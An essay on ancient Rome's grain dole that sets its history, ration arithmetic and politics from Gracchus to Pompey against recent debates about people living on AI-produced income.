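# What ancient grain distributions show about living on wealth that others control

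## Rome's grain supply and the people who relied on it

For more than five centuries, with interruptions, the Roman state sold or gave grain to some of the citizens of its capital. The politician Gaius Gracchus began the practice with a law in 123 BC. Under Augustus, the first emperor (27 BC to AD 14), it settled into a free monthly ration for about 200,000 men. Historians call this ration the grain dole (in Latin *frumentatio*) and the citizens who received it the *plebs frumentaria*. The Romans used a broader word, *annona*, for the city's whole food supply and the state's care for it, and most of the annona did not involve handouts.

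The grain grew mainly in Sicily, North Africa and Egypt, all provinces that Rome had conquered. The people who ate it in the capital neither farmed nor owned that land, and under the emperors they had no say in who governed it. The dole is therefore one of the longest-lasting known cases of a large population drawing part of its living from wealth it neither produced nor controlled. It raises the question of what happens to people in that position, including whether the payments last and whether the recipients have any means of defending them.

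Writers on artificial intelligence have recently turned to Rome because machines may one day produce much of the income that people live on. In *Frumentatio!*, Betteridge (2026) responds to a post by Elon Musk that called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal cheque, as the remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Betteridge replies that the emperors also fed people who had already lost their economic independence, and that the food made them manageable. Gupta (2026), in *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire*, looks to Rome for early examples of people handing over so many tasks and decisions that they lose control. These comparisons depend on who the Roman poor were, how they came to need the grain, and how much of their living it supplied, the last of which can largely be worked out with simple arithmetic.

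### Where the grain came from

Rome had a million inhabitants, while most Roman cities had two or three thousand, the archaeologist Kim Bowes says in *Kim Bowes on the Economic Lives of Rome's Ninety Percent* (2026), an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. No count of Rome's whole population survives, so every figure is an inference. A table in *Feeding the City*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives 790,000 to 1,090,000 people for the time of Augustus. The classicist Whitney Oates put the population at 1,250,000.

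The surrounding countryside could not feed so many people, and carting grain from further inland cost too much. Diocletian's maximum prices of AD 301, also listed in the MIT slides, allow a rough calculation. Wheat cost 100 denarii per military measure of one and a half modii (a modius was about 8.7 litres, or 6.5 kg of wheat). Shipping that amount from Alexandria to Rome cost 16 denarii, while carting a wagonload of perhaps 90 modii cost 20 denarii a mile. At these prices, sea freight from Egypt added 16 percent to the price of wheat, and the same money would have moved it only 48 miles by wagon.

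Sicily supplied the city first, then the lands around Carthage in what is now Tunisia, and then Egypt, which Augustus annexed in 30 BC. Part of this grain was tax. The best figures come from Sicily in the late 70s BC, because Cicero prosecuted its governor, Verres, for extortion and went through the accounts in court. According to *The Population of Rome* (Oates, 1934), Sicilian farmers owed Rome a tithe of 3 million modii a year. The state also made them sell it a second tithe of the same size at 3 sesterces a modius, and another 800,000 modii at 3½. Rome therefore bought more than half of the 6.8 million modii, at prices it set itself.

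Egypt also paid in kind. *The Seed of Principate* (Ruter 2016), an undergraduate thesis that draws on the standard handbooks, traces the grain from village threshing floors to state granaries, then by donkey and river boat to Alexandria. Officials made wealthy locals supply three donkeys each for a year at a time. Private shipowners carried the grain from Alexandria to the mouth of the Tiber, where the state paid them on delivery. Porters then moved it onto barges, which teams of men or oxen towed 22 miles upriver to Rome.

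Rome got grain through the market as well as through tax. Kessler and Temin (2006) argue in *The organization of the grain trade in the early Roman Empire* that merchants organised the city's imports. The historian Bret Devereaux estimates that about 80 percent of the city's grain reached consumers through something like a free market. Ruter, by contrast, holds that grain came in mainly as tax and as rent from the emperor's own estates. These views are closer than they seem, because the state sold some of its tax grain and private captains carried public cargoes. Grain that left Egypt as tax could therefore end up for sale in a shop. The dole was only the part of the state's grain that officials handed to registered citizens, while other parts went to soldiers, officials and buyers.

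### What five modii a month could feed

The ration was five modii of wheat a month, or about 33 kg. That is about 1.1 kg a day, which provides roughly 3,600 kilocalories, more than one adult needs.

Oates compares the dole with other allowances recorded by ancient writers. The elder Cato, a landowner known for stinginess, gave his farm labourers 4 modii a month, 4½ in summer, and gave 3 to staff who did lighter work. A Roman infantryman got about 4. Seneca mentions a slave's allowance of 5, and a speaker in the historian Sallust's work sneers that the citizen's five modii were hardly better than prison food. The dole was about the same as, or slightly more than, what an employer or jailer would issue to one man.

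The recipient usually had a family, however, and the evidence points to one ration for each household head. Devereaux, in *On Bread and Circuses*, estimates that a household of two adults and several children needed 100 to 200 modii a year. The dole supplied 60, so the family had to find another 40 to 140 elsewhere. The state also handed out raw grain, which the recipient had to grind and bake himself or take to a bakery that kept a share as its fee.

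The MIT table puts recipients and their dependants at 520,000, or 2.6 people for each of the 200,000 rations, which suggests smaller families. If each person ate 3 modii a month, a low average that allows for children, the household needed about 94 modii a year and the dole covered just under two thirds of that. By Devereaux's figures, the dole covered between 30 and 60 percent. Either way, the family had to pay for the rest of its bread, and for its oil, wine, vegetables, fuel and rent.

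### The dole's share of the city's grain

At 60 modii each, 200,000 recipients took 12 million modii of grain a year, or about 78,000 tonnes. That may have been anywhere from a fifth to nearly half of what the city ate, because no ancient author states the total outright.

The highest commonly used estimate of Rome's yearly grain supply, 60 million modii, combines two ancient statements. According to a late Roman summary of imperial history, Egypt sent 20 million modii a year under Augustus. Josephus, a Jewish historian of the first century AD, wrote that Africa fed Rome for eight months of the year and Egypt for four. If Egypt's third was 20 million, the total was 60 million. This calculation leaves out Sicily, and numerals in manuscripts are easily miscopied.

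Karl Julius Beloch, the German historian whose 1886 work founded the study of ancient population, estimated less than half as much. He started from a biography of the emperor Septimius Severus (AD 193 to 211), which says Severus left a reserve large enough to use 75,000 modii a day, and a note on the poet Lucan, which gives Rome 80,000 a day. These figures equal about 27 and 29 million modii a year. Oates objected that the two sources describe periods some 250 years apart, and that Severus's reserve was probably only the state's portion of the supply. Geoffrey Rickman's *The Corn Supply of Ancient Rome* (1980) gives an intermediate estimate of 40 million.

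| Estimate of the city's yearly grain | Dole's share (12 million modii) |
|---|---|
| 60 million modii (Oates) | 20% |
| 40 million modii (Rickman) | 30% |
| 27 to 29 million modii (Beloch) | 41 to 44% |

These totals can be checked against the population. Sixty million modii among a million people would give every resident, infants included, the full five modii a month. Oates avoided this by raising the population to 1,250,000 and lowering the average to 4 modii a month, but that still means about 2,900 kilocalories a day from grain alone, averaged across men, women and children, which is too much. If the population in the MIT table ate 3 modii a head each month, the city needed 28 to 39 million modii a year, and the dole supplied between 31 and 42 percent of it. Devereaux's estimate of four fifths for the market fits the 60 million total, so it is probably too high.

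Even on the lowest estimate of the city's total grain, though, the dole supplied less than half. Slaves, recent migrants and other residents who were not on the register got no ration, and registered families had to buy more grain than they were given, so the price of bread concerned nearly everyone. Devereaux sees the dole mainly as a way to steady that price, because people who knew that the emperor held a large stock had less reason to hoard, and hoarding could turn a poor harvest into a famine.

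### Conquest, slave estates and the growth of the city

Betteridge states as fact the familiar explanation for why so many people lived in a city that could not feed them: large estates worked by slaves had taken over the small farms of free citizens, and the dole was how Rome dealt with the consequences. If that is right, the Roman poor lived on handouts from the class that had taken their land, and their situation closely resembles that of workers displaced by machines.

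The historian and sociologist Keith Hopkins gave the theory its fullest form in *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978). Wars overseas kept peasant soldiers away from their farms for years. The wars also brought plunder and captives to the rich, who invested the plunder in Italian land and put the captives to work on it. Families who lost their plots moved to Rome or took land that the state assigned elsewhere. Those in Rome bought wine and oil from the new estates, and provincial taxes helped to feed them. Hopkins estimated that between 80 and 8 BC about half the free adult men of Italy left their farms for towns or for new land.

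Later historians accept that this happened to some people but doubt that it happened to so many. Nathan Rosenstein, in *Rome at War* (2004), calculated how much labour a small farm needed as a family aged. He concluded that most farms could spare a son for the army, because Roman men tended to marry late, after their years of service. He argued that the countryside of the second century BC suffered from having too many people on too little land. Alessandro Launaro, in *Peasants and Slaves* (2011), compared archaeological surveys from across Italy, in which teams walk the fields and date farm sites by their broken pottery. He found no general collapse of small farms between 200 BC and AD 100, and in many districts their number grew. But pottery doesn't show who owned a farm, and some of these households may have been tenants on a rich man's land.

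The cost of keeping slaves also limited their use on farms. Bowes points out that Roman landowners disputed which crops repaid slave labour, since farm work is seasonal and an owner had to feed and clothe a slave all year. She thinks free labour was plentiful and cheap. Not everyone in Rome came from an Italian farm, either. The MIT table includes 150,000 to 200,000 freed slaves and their families, people whom conquest or trade had brought to the city as slaves.

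Displacement explains some of Rome's growth, but nobody can say how much. The rest came from younger sons without land, people looking for wages and freed slaves. The strong version of the parallel, in which the dole compensated a dispossessed class, holds only if Hopkins's numbers are roughly right.

### Work in the city

Grain recipients worked. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, argues against an older view that free hired labour was marginal in a slave society. He writes that free townspeople earned wages and could change occupation without hereditary or guild barriers. The grain supply also created work for porters, bargemen, millers and bakers. Much of the work was casual, and Devereaux describes the poor as underemployed, with day labourers unsure each morning whether they would have a job.

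Pay was low even when people could get work. In HistoryExtra's *Could you have survived in ancient Rome?* (2026), Bowes writes that unskilled wages would not keep one person, let alone a family. People combined several sources of income. A butcher sold hay on the side, women spun wool by the ounce and lent small sums, and children swept leaves or hauled water. Bowes's evidence comes from the whole empire, much of it from Egypt, and life in the capital may have differed. But it is consistent with a grain ration that left people needing other income.

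The dole was a solid supplement to a worker's income. Devereaux once estimated that it cost the treasury about 60 million sesterces a year, or 300 per recipient. A legionary under Augustus earned 900 a year. A dockworker who received wheat worth a third of a soldier's pay could survive a bad month more easily than his unregistered neighbour, but he still had to work.

The picture of an idle crowd comes from writers who did not live among it. Roman history "is peopled by the rich", Bowes writes, as quoted in a review in F&D (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The rich also wrote nearly all of its literary sources. Cicero equated working for wages with servitude. Juvenal, who coined the phrase "bread and circuses" in the early second century AD, was a satirist mocking a people who no longer had votes to sell, and Devereaux notes that he does not blame the bread for that loss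 anywhere in the poem. Bowes instead uses account books, excavated goods and skeletons, which give more information about the other nine tenths of the population but are less helpful on the dole. Wilson (2024), in *Trade in the Roman Empire*, observes that the great harbours near the mouth of the Tiber survive but the grain has perished, so the institutions behind it have left almost no material trace.

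## Gaius Gracchus's law of 123 BC and the fight over cheap grain

The public ration began as a sale in 123 BC, when Gaius Gracchus carried a law under which the state sold wheat to citizens in Rome every month at 6⅓ asses a modius (the as was a small bronze coin, four to the sesterce). Gaius was one of that year's ten tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them and who could propose laws and veto the acts of other magistrates. His elder brother Tiberius, a tribune in 133 BC, had passed a law to share out public land before a group of senators and their followers clubbed him to death.

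### What the law provided

No text of the grain law survives, and none of the writers who describe it were alive when it passed. Garnsey and Rathbone (1985), in *The Background to the Grain Law of Gaius Gracchus*, separate what these writers report from what historians have filled in. A summary of a lost book of Livy gives the price. Appian, a Greek historian of the second century AD, adds that the sales were monthly and open to each citizen, rich or poor. Gracchus also had the state build granaries. Historians infer the other details, including the ration of five modii, the minimum age of fourteen and the right of freed slaves to buy, from how the system worked later. Nobody knows how many men bought grain in the first years.

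The odd price of 6⅓ asses a modius makes sense when multiplied by the monthly ration of five modii. The total was 31⅔ asses, almost exactly two silver denarii at 16 asses each, and Garnsey and Rathbone suspect that buyers handed over two coins. Devereaux (2025), in *Collections*, converts the price to a little over 2.5 sesterces a modius, but that uses an exchange rate Rome had dropped around 140 BC. At the rate in Gracchus's day, it was about 1.6 sesterces. Fifty years later the state paid Sicilian farmers 3 to 3½ sesterces a modius, so by that measure buyers paid about half of what the grain cost before shipping.

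The Roman state had sold cheap grain before Gracchus. Devereaux points out that Livy records state efforts to even out prices from 508 BC. In 203 and 201 BC, when grain was plentiful, the aediles, the magistrates in charge of the markets, sold it at 4 asses a modius. In silver, that was nearly the same as Gracchus's price, because the as was then worth more. But until Gracchus made cheap grain a standing entitlement in 123 BC, Romans got it only if there was a glut or if that year's aedile was generous.

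Garnsey and Rathbone look for Gracchus's reasons for the law in the preceding twenty years. They put the city's population at about 250,000 and its yearly need at 7½ million modii of grain, only a little more than Sicily sent or sold to the state in Cicero's day. Rome could find enough grain in a normal year, but it had little storage, and its officials improvised whenever a harvest failed. In 129 BC an aedile arranged to bring wheat from Thessaly in northern Greece. This depended on Thessaly having a surplus, on his having the right contacts and on private shippers being free to carry it. Rome's armies also competed with the city for food, and the number of legions rose from five to nine between 126 and 124 BC.

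Gracchus had seen the problem from the supply side. He spent those years in Sardinia, normally one of Rome's sources of grain, as quaestor, the officer who managed a commander's money and stores. The quaestor also deducted the cost of the infantry's monthly wheat from their pay at a set price. Gracchus then offered civilians a similar arrangement, with a fixed amount of grain at a fixed price, drawn from stocks planned in advance.

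The state sold the grain at a loss and covered the loss with provincial taxes. In 133 BC the last king of Pergamum, in what is now western Turkey, left his kingdom to the Roman people in his will. Gracchus had the right to collect its taxes auctioned in Rome to companies of rich contractors. This new province, called Asia, supplied money, while the grain still came from the west. The Romans who bought the grain had no direct control over any of these places, but they elected the men who governed them and could vote on laws that spent the proceeds, powers their descendants under the emperors did not have.

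### Two ancient views of the law

Cicero said in 56 BC that the plebs had liked the law because it gave them plenty of food without work. Respectable men had fought it, he said, because it drew the plebs away from hard work into idleness and drained the treasury.

The charge of idleness is weak. A buyer had to find two denarii every month for a ration that could not feed his whole household, and Garnsey and Rathbone stress that the very poor still depended on the charity of the very rich. The charge about the treasury is harder to judge without knowing the number of buyers. If 60,000 men, about a quarter of the city's inhabitants, took the full ration, the state would have lost some 5 million sesterces a year at the later Sicilian price. That would have been a serious expense but hardly ruinous, since it was roughly the pay of two legions at a time when the state had up to nine in the field.

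Cicero's opinion also changed with his audience. In *De Lege Agraria*, his speeches of 63 BC against a land bill, he told a crowd of citizens that the Gracchi were brilliant men devoted to the Roman people. He complained about the grain law in works for readers of his own class and in a speech to a well-off jury. No surviving ancient account sets out to defend the law, though a few of Gracchus's own words survive in quotations. In one speech he told the assembly that he wanted them to increase "your revenues", so that they could more easily serve their own interests and the state's. Florus, a second-century AD historian, preserves a similar argument, asking what could be fairer than for a people in need to live off its own treasury.

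Cicero tells a story about Lucius Calpurnius Piso, a former consul who had led the opposition to the bill. After it became law, Piso came with everybody else to collect his grain. Gracchus saw him in the crowd and asked, so that all could hear, how he reconciled this with his speeches against the bill. Piso answered that he would rather not have Gracchus share out his property among the citizens, but that if Gracchus did so, he would ask for his portion.

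The joke depends on the idea that the treasury belonged in some sense to men like Piso. That claim was weak by 123 BC, because citizens had paid no direct tax on their land for 44 years and the money came from the provinces. Gracchus's claim that it belonged to the whole people also had a gap, since he meant citizens who lived in or near Rome. Rome's Italian allies had fought in the same wars. Devereaux explains that they used to receive an equal share of the plunder, but the taxes that replaced it went to Rome alone. Neither man's argument included the farmers of Sicily and Asia, whose payments supported the system.

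### Spurius Maelius and the fear of private givers

Apart from the cost, senators had an older objection to feeding the people, which was that it could help a man make himself king. According to Livy, a rich plebeian named Spurius Maelius bought up grain during a famine in 439 BC and gave it to the poor. Lucius Minucius, the official in charge of the food supply, reported that Maelius was collecting weapons and planning to make himself king. The senate had the aged Cincinnatus appointed dictator, an emergency magistrate with supreme power. When Maelius refused to appear before him, Cincinnatus's deputy, Servilius Ahala, killed him. The state demolished Maelius's house and sold his grain cheaply to the people.

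The story's moral is that a private man who feeds the poor gains a following, and a large enough following can make him a king. A public law partly removed this danger, because citizens now had the state to thank for their grain. But the law could still win support for the man who proposed it, and Gracchus won a second year as tribune. He failed to win a third, and in 121 BC a consul's armed force hunted him to his death. The grain sales continued after he died.

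Historians suspect that the politics of Gracchus's own lifetime shaped the tale. There is no other secure evidence for the office Minucius holds in it, prefect of the grain supply, before the reign of Augustus. Men of the Minucius family issued coins in 135 and 134 BC showing a monument to their ancestor with ears of grain, so they were publicizing the connection just before the Gracchi came to power. The story also conveniently explains two names. Ahala supposedly hid his dagger in his armpit, *ala* in Latin, and an open space in Rome called the Aequimaelium was said to be the site of the flattened house.

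The most suggestive clue is that two earlier writers left the dictator out of the story, according to Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian working in Augustan Rome. They made Ahala a private citizen who killed Maelius on the senate's instructions. One of them was Piso, the man in the grain queue, who was also consul in the year Tiberius Gracchus died. Scipio Nasica, who led the attack on Tiberius, held no magistracy at the time either, so his defenders had reason to want a respectable precedent. Cicero later cited Ahala as one. But the other writer, Cincius, worked around 200 BC, so the outline of the story is older than the Gracchi. The story is poor evidence for what happened in 439 BC and is more useful for showing what senators feared three centuries later.

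In a companion story with the roles reversed, grain reached Rome from Sicily after a shortage in 491 BC, and the nobleman Coriolanus urged the senate to keep the price high until the plebs gave up their tribunes. In *Ab urbe condita*, Livy declines to say whether the senators should have done this but thinks they could have. His readers could therefore easily imagine the food supply being used against either the senate or the people.

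### Repeal and return

Over the next sixty years politicians enlarged the scheme, cut it, abolished it and brought it back. In either 103 or 100 BC the tribune Saturninus tried to lower the price to five sixths of an as, about an eighth of what Gracchus had charged. Caepio, one of the quaestors in charge of the treasury, told the senate that the state could not afford it, and the senate declared that the bill was against the public interest. When Saturninus went ahead with the vote, Caepio and his friends broke down the gangways that voters used and knocked over the ballot baskets. Yet Caepio and a colleague struck coins, which survive, with an inscription marking them for buying grain by decree of the senate. He was willing to spend public money on the food supply, but objected to Saturninus's price and perhaps to Saturninus.

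At an unknown date, a tribune named Marcus Octavius replaced Gracchus's law with a more modest one. Cicero approved of it, calling it bearable for the state and necessary for the plebs. This is the nearest any hostile source comes to admitting that the city needed regular public grain. Cicero does not mention what the law changed. The nineteenth-century historian Mommsen guessed in *The History of Rome* that it limited the number of recipients, but a higher price or a smaller ration would fit Cicero's words just as well.

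The general Sulla, who became dictator after winning a civil war, went further. He stripped the tribunes of most of their powers and had ended the grain sales by 81 BC. The evidence for the abolition is indirect. In Sallust's *Histories*, the consul Lepidus complains in 78 BC that the Roman people, lately rulers of the nations, no longer have even a slave's rations. A fragment of a later historian seems to record that Lepidus brought back the five modii and that nobody opposed him. Peter Garnsey's *Food and politics*, a chapter of his 1988 book on ancient famine, places the return of regular sales only in 73 BC. If Lepidus did pass a law, it worked badly or did not last, because Sallust describes severe shortages in 75 BC. That year a crowd attacked both consuls as they escorted a candidate along the Sacred Way, and chased them to the nearer consul's house. A few days later one of the consuls,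 Cotta, put on mourning clothes and told the people that war had cut the state's revenues and shrunk the fleet that protected their supplies.

In 73 BC the consuls Lucullus and Cassius passed a law that funded regular purchases of Sicilian grain. Santangelo (2014), in *Roman Politics in the 70s b.c.*, counts the corn supply among the decade's central policy disputes, alongside the powers of the tribunes. The usual figure of 40,000 recipients for the revived scheme comes from Cicero's remark that a month's grain for the Roman plebs was about 33,000 medimni. A medimnus was a Greek measure of six modii, so that makes 198,000 modii, or enough for 39,600 men at five each. Mommsen observed that far more citizens than that lived in Rome, so the law must have restricted the list somehow. The figure may be rough, since Cicero was only looking for a striking comparison in a prosecution speech. The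 subsidy was modest in any case, at about 3.4 million sesterces a year based on the price the state paid for Sicily's second tithe.

Sallust has the tribune Licinius Macer attack this law soon after it passed. Macer tells the people that the nobles "have valued all your liberties at five modii per man". The sneer about prison food comes from the same speech. He adds that even a generous allowance would be an insult, because the people would be thanking their oppressors for what was already theirs. Piso had likewise stood in line for a share of what he considered his own property.

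Macer also urged citizens to refuse military service and let the nobles fight their own wars if they meant to keep the profits. He did not ask for civil war or for a mass walkout like those of the early plebs. Sallust wrote this speech some thirty years afterwards, and he despised the nobility, so we cannot tell from it how ordinary citizens felt about the grain. Later events do not suggest that the grain had pacified them. The demand for the tribunes' old powers continued, and in 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus restored those powers.

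The biggest expansion came from Cato the Younger, the senate's most stubborn conservative and great-grandson of the Cato who strictly rationed his farm labourers. At the end of 63 BC the government had just put down a conspiracy led by Catiline, a nobleman who promised to cancel debts, and Julius Caesar was winning over the poor. Plutarch writes that Cato, as tribune, feared an uprising and persuaded the senate to extend the grain to the poor and landless. The new scheme cost 1,250 talents a year, or 30 million sesterces.

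Plutarch gives 30 million sesterces as the total in one biography and as an addition to the budget in another. Either way, the number of recipients must have jumped. At Sicilian grain prices, selling at Gracchus's price meant a subsidy of 85 to 115 sesterces per man each year, so 30 million would have covered about 260,000 to 350,000 men. Higher grain prices and shipping costs would lower that estimate, but even half of it is several times the 40,000 recipients of a decade earlier.

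Cato was less of an exception than he looks. In her doctoral thesis, *Fruits of Empire*, Rushmer (2024) finds that most of the known grain laws came from politicians outside the *popularis* camp, which appealed to the people over the senate's head. Senators fought land redistribution to the end, but she argues that they largely left the grain scheme running once it existed because it made the city easier to govern. She also doubts that Gracchus's law ended politicians' competitive generosity, since special distributions did not become noticeably rarer after it. Sulla's abolition of the scheme fits her account less well, but it lasted eight years at most.

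### The end of the citizen tax

Rushmer explains why the elite kept supplying grain, but not what the recipients could have done if the elite had decided to stop. One answer starts 44 years before Gracchus's law, when citizens stopped paying for the state themselves.

From about 406 BC Rome paid its infantry from a levy on citizens' property called *tributum*. Every five years citizens declared what they owned. When a campaign ended, officials worked out what each district owed its soldiers. The richest landowners there paid the men from their own estates, then collected the money from their neighbours in proportion to what each neighbour owned. The rate was low, by modern estimates between 0.2 and 0.46 percent of a family's total wealth, but armies went out nearly every year and the levy was the state's largest source of revenue. In 167 BC, after seizing the treasure of the defeated kingdom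 of Macedon, the state suspended the levy.

Tan (2017), in *Power and public finance at Rome, 264-49 BCE*, argues that the levy had restrained Rome's leaders. A consul who wanted a war needed the citizens' money as well as their votes, so he had to persuade them and offer something in return. Once the provinces paid, he no longer needed to. Political scientists make much the same argument about rentier states that live on oil. Tan (2022), in *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic*, draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's work on early modern Europe for the general principle that people who have something to withhold can usually get something in return for it.

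The grain recipients had no payment to withhold. A government that cut off a taxpayer's benefits risked its revenue, whereas Sulla saved money by ending the grain sales. Citizens could still vote, riot or refuse military service, but all three are harder to organise than not paying, and Sulla had also weakened the tribunes who did most of the organising.

One problem with the argument is that the levy fell on property, so the landless paid nothing and had no leverage as taxpayers to lose when it ended. By one estimate that Tan cites, only about 14 percent of citizens owned no land in the period of the levy, but they were the people most likely to end up in Rome and need cheap grain. Tan's later article also shifts the emphasis away from ordinary taxpayers. In it, Tan argues that the levy mainly benefited the wealthy landowners who collected it, by giving them bargaining power in politics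 and a firmer hold on their neighbours, and that its chief effect was calm among the elite. Politics became unstable three or four decades after the levy ended, roughly when the Gracchi appeared.

Citizens lost one means of pressure when the tax ended in 167 BC, but they kept others until men like Sulla had armies that would march on the city. They won the secret ballot for elections in 139 BC, for most trials in 137 and for legislation in 131. In 138 BC the tribune Curiatius demanded that the consuls buy grain to bring prices down. Scipio Nasica, one of the consuls, told the angry crowd that he knew better than they did what was good for the state. But when the consuls refused that year to let the tribunes exempt men from conscription, Curiatius and a colleague put them both in prison. Rome still needed its citizens as soldiers, which gave the tribunes a means of pressure.

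Jérôme France's history of Roman taxation treats 167 BC as one of two turning points, according to a review in H-Soz-Kult, an online journal for historians. But he raises a more basic doubt by asking whether the idea of taxpayers bargaining for political rights is a modern one that does not belong in antiquity. Tan replies that the mechanism doesn't need a theory of representation, only someone who wants money and someone who can refuse to provide it.

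Romans connected paying tax with having a part in government at least once. The levy came back in 43 BC during the civil wars after Caesar's murder, and the following year the three generals who ruled Rome ordered the city's 1,400 richest women to pay for their campaigns. A woman named Hortensia led a protest into the Forum and, in Appian's version of her speech, asked why women should pay tax when they had no part in offices, commands or government. The generals told their attendants to drive the women away, but the crowd took the women's side, and the next day the generals cut the list to 400.

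## Clodius, Pompey and free grain, 58 to 56 BC

In 58 BC the tribune Publius Clodius abolished the charge of 6⅓ asses a modius that Gaius Gracchus had set 65 years earlier, so a citizen could now collect his five modii of grain a month for free. Clodius also put one of his followers in charge of the distribution. Less than two years later Pompey, Rome's most famous general, held the job, and senators were arguing over how large an army and how much money should go with it.

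Only plebeians could be tribunes, and Clodius came from a patrician family. He got round the rule in 59 BC by having a plebeian of about twenty adopt him and immediately release him from the adoption. As tribune he drove Cicero into exile for having executed Catiline's associates without trial. This affects the evidence, because almost everything known about Clodius's year in office comes from speeches Cicero made after he returned (Russell 2016, *Why did Clodius shut the shops?*).

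The grain was less secure before Clodius than its long history suggests. In the summer of 59 BC a theatre crowd cheered lines that seemed aimed at Pompey, and clapped harder for a young opponent of Caesar than for Caesar himself, who was consul that year. Cicero wrote to his friend Atticus that Caesar's side was furious and threatening the law that gave rich men reserved seats, and even the grain law. The threats came to nothing, but the most powerful men in Rome had thought of the grain as something they could take away from people who booed them.

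### What free grain cost

In 56 BC Cicero, defending the former tribune Sestius, told a jury that giving up the charge of 6⅓ asses per modius had cut the state's revenues by nearly a fifth. A man who bought 60 modii a year at that price paid 95 sesterces. Caesar found 320,000 names on the list when he cut it in 46 BC. If that many were already drawing grain in 58, the state lost about 30 million sesterces a year.

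Clodius's change would have cost a fifth of the revenue only if Rome took in about 150 million. According to Plutarch, placards in Pompey's triumph of 61 BC put the revenue at 200 million before his conquests in the East and 340 million after them. The change cost about 9 percent of the higher figure. Cicero's claim fits much better if he was counting the whole scheme. Cato's extension a few years earlier had already cost 30 million, which brings the total to 60 million, or just under 18 percent. So Cicero may well have blamed Clodius for the whole cost, even though half of it came from Cato, whom the same speech praises at length. The figures are too uncertain to prove this, since the revenue totals come from a general's triumph rather than from accounts, and the list of recipients was probably shorter in 58 than in 46.

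Clodius did bring in new money. He carried a law annexing Cyprus, though its king had given Rome no cause for war. He sent Cato to carry out the annexation, which also got Cato out of Rome. The king poisoned himself, and Cato brought home nearly 7,000 talents by Plutarch's count. This was about 168 million sesterces, enough to replace the lost payments for more than five years.

Rising (2019), in *Bread and Bandits*, argues that Clodius was trying to relieve high costs that Cato's law had caused by raising demand, whereas historians have often treated Clodius's grain law as a crowd-pleaser that wrecked the supply. On Rising's view, Cyprus was part of a wider debate about piracy in the eastern Mediterranean, which was making grain expensive and deliveries unreliable. This is compatible with the view that Rome wanted Cyprus for its money, since the island could provide both funds and a naval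 base, and in either case the Cypriots paid without being consulted.

### Sextus Cloelius and the granary keys

Clodius put his follower Sextus Cloelius, a public clerk, in charge of the grain. Older editions call him Sextus Clodius. Cicero attacked the appointment in *De Domo Sua*, his speech of 57 BC to the priests deciding whether he could have his house back. He says that Clodius's law gave Cloelius, whom he calls a destitute criminal and a glutton, all the public and private grain, the provinces that grew it, the contractors and the keys of the granaries.

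Cicero must be exaggerating about private grain and whole provinces, but his claims about the contractors and the keys are more believable. A clerk was a sensible choice for a job made up of lists and receipts. Earlier grain laws had left the work to elected magistrates, whereas Cloelius owed his position to one politician and answered to him. Holding the keys and the list would have let him favour some recipients and delay others.

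The grain list may have been burned to keep it from being checked. In April 56 BC Cicero accused Cloelius of burning public records with his own hands. He later said that Clodius had set fire to the Temple of the Nymphs to destroy a register kept there. He called the register a *recensio*, which resembles the term for a revision of the grain list, and some historians suspect that it was the grain list.

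### The shortage of 57 BC

Grain prices were unstable in the summer of 57 BC. By Cicero's account they fell suddenly on the day the senate voted to recall him from exile, and rose again when he came home in early September. He suggests that the gods approved of his recall, but he also reports a better explanation, that prices followed people's fear of civil war. The harvest could not have changed that quickly, so merchants must have been holding back or releasing stock according to what they expected.

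Cicero blames the shortage on Clodius's law, yet earlier in the same speech he gives three other causes: the grain provinces had none to send, dealers had exported grain to get higher prices abroad, and some people were storing it. The Italian historian Guglielmo Ferrero, writing in the early twentieth century, mainly blamed Clodius's huge purchases and careless distributions, though he also thought that disorder had frightened the merchants. But free grain changes who pays for bread more than how much people eat, and most of the recipients were already eating in Rome. The law could still have made the shortage worse by drawing migrants to the city, or by emptying the state's granaries faster than officials refilled them.

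On 7 September crowds went first to the theatre and then to the senate's meeting on the Capitol. Cassius Dio, writing more than two centuries later, says in his *Roman History* that they first threatened to kill the senators with their own hands and then threatened to burn them alive, along with the temples. People threw stones at the consul Metellus, who blamed two of Clodius's men. Cicero's letter to Atticus describes the crowd shouting, at Clodius's prompting, that the scarcity was Cicero's fault. But he also writes that both the common people and the aristocrats were calling for Pompey to take over the supply, and that Pompey wanted the job.

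Nearly all the former consuls stayed at home, saying it was not safe to vote. Cicero proposed that the senate ask Pompey to act, and the motion passed. The next day, a full senate gave Pompey everything he asked for.

### Pompey's command

The consuls drafted a law giving Pompey control of the grain supply throughout the world for five years. Dio adds that he held the rank of proconsul, with a consul's authority in Italy and abroad. Pompey asked for fifteen legates, or deputies, and named Cicero first. Cicero accepted on condition that he could leave whenever he liked, and he seems to have done no work. His brother Quintus went to Sardinia for Pompey. Plutarch writes that the command covered harbours, markets and the distribution of crops, and made Pompey master of Rome's lands and seas once again.

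A tribune named Messius proposed a much broader bill, which would have given Pompey power over all the state's money, a fleet, an army, and authority in the provinces greater than that of their governors. Cicero called it intolerable and said it made the consuls' law look modest. Pompey said he preferred the consuls' version, while his friends said they preferred Messius's. Mommsen concluded that the senate accepted the plan in principle but cut much of its substance. The fleet, the army and the superior authority were in fact dropped.

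Rome had a practical reason for giving the work to one man. Grain came from several provinces, each under a governor who served a short term and did not answer to the others, and the city's own magistrates changed every year. Nobody was responsible for the whole route from farm to granary, so in a shortage there was no single official for the senate to instruct or the crowd to blame. Ten years earlier, Rome had dealt with piracy by giving Pompey command of the entire Mediterranean, and he had cleared it of pirates in a few months. According to Cicero, grain prices fell on the day of that appointment, before Pompey had done anything. Such an appointment can increase supply by itself, because hoarders who expect prices to fall have a reason to sell.

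There was also a political reason. The crowd could not put pressure on a Sicilian landowner or a shipper in Africa, but it could surround the senate and frighten it, and it got a result within a day. This leverage was real but limited, because the rioters won a more capable manager and gained no say over what he did afterwards. Clodius objected on principle that the state should give no individual extraordinary powers. Cicero replied that Clodius had done exactly this with Cato and Cyprus, though he did not mention that Clodius had also done it with Cloelius.

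Clodius claimed that the scarcity had been arranged so that the law appointing Pompey would pass. Others thought the consul Spinther had backed the appointment to keep Pompey busy, because Spinther himself wanted the profitable task of restoring the exiled king of Egypt to his throne. Plutarch reports both stories but gives no proof of either.

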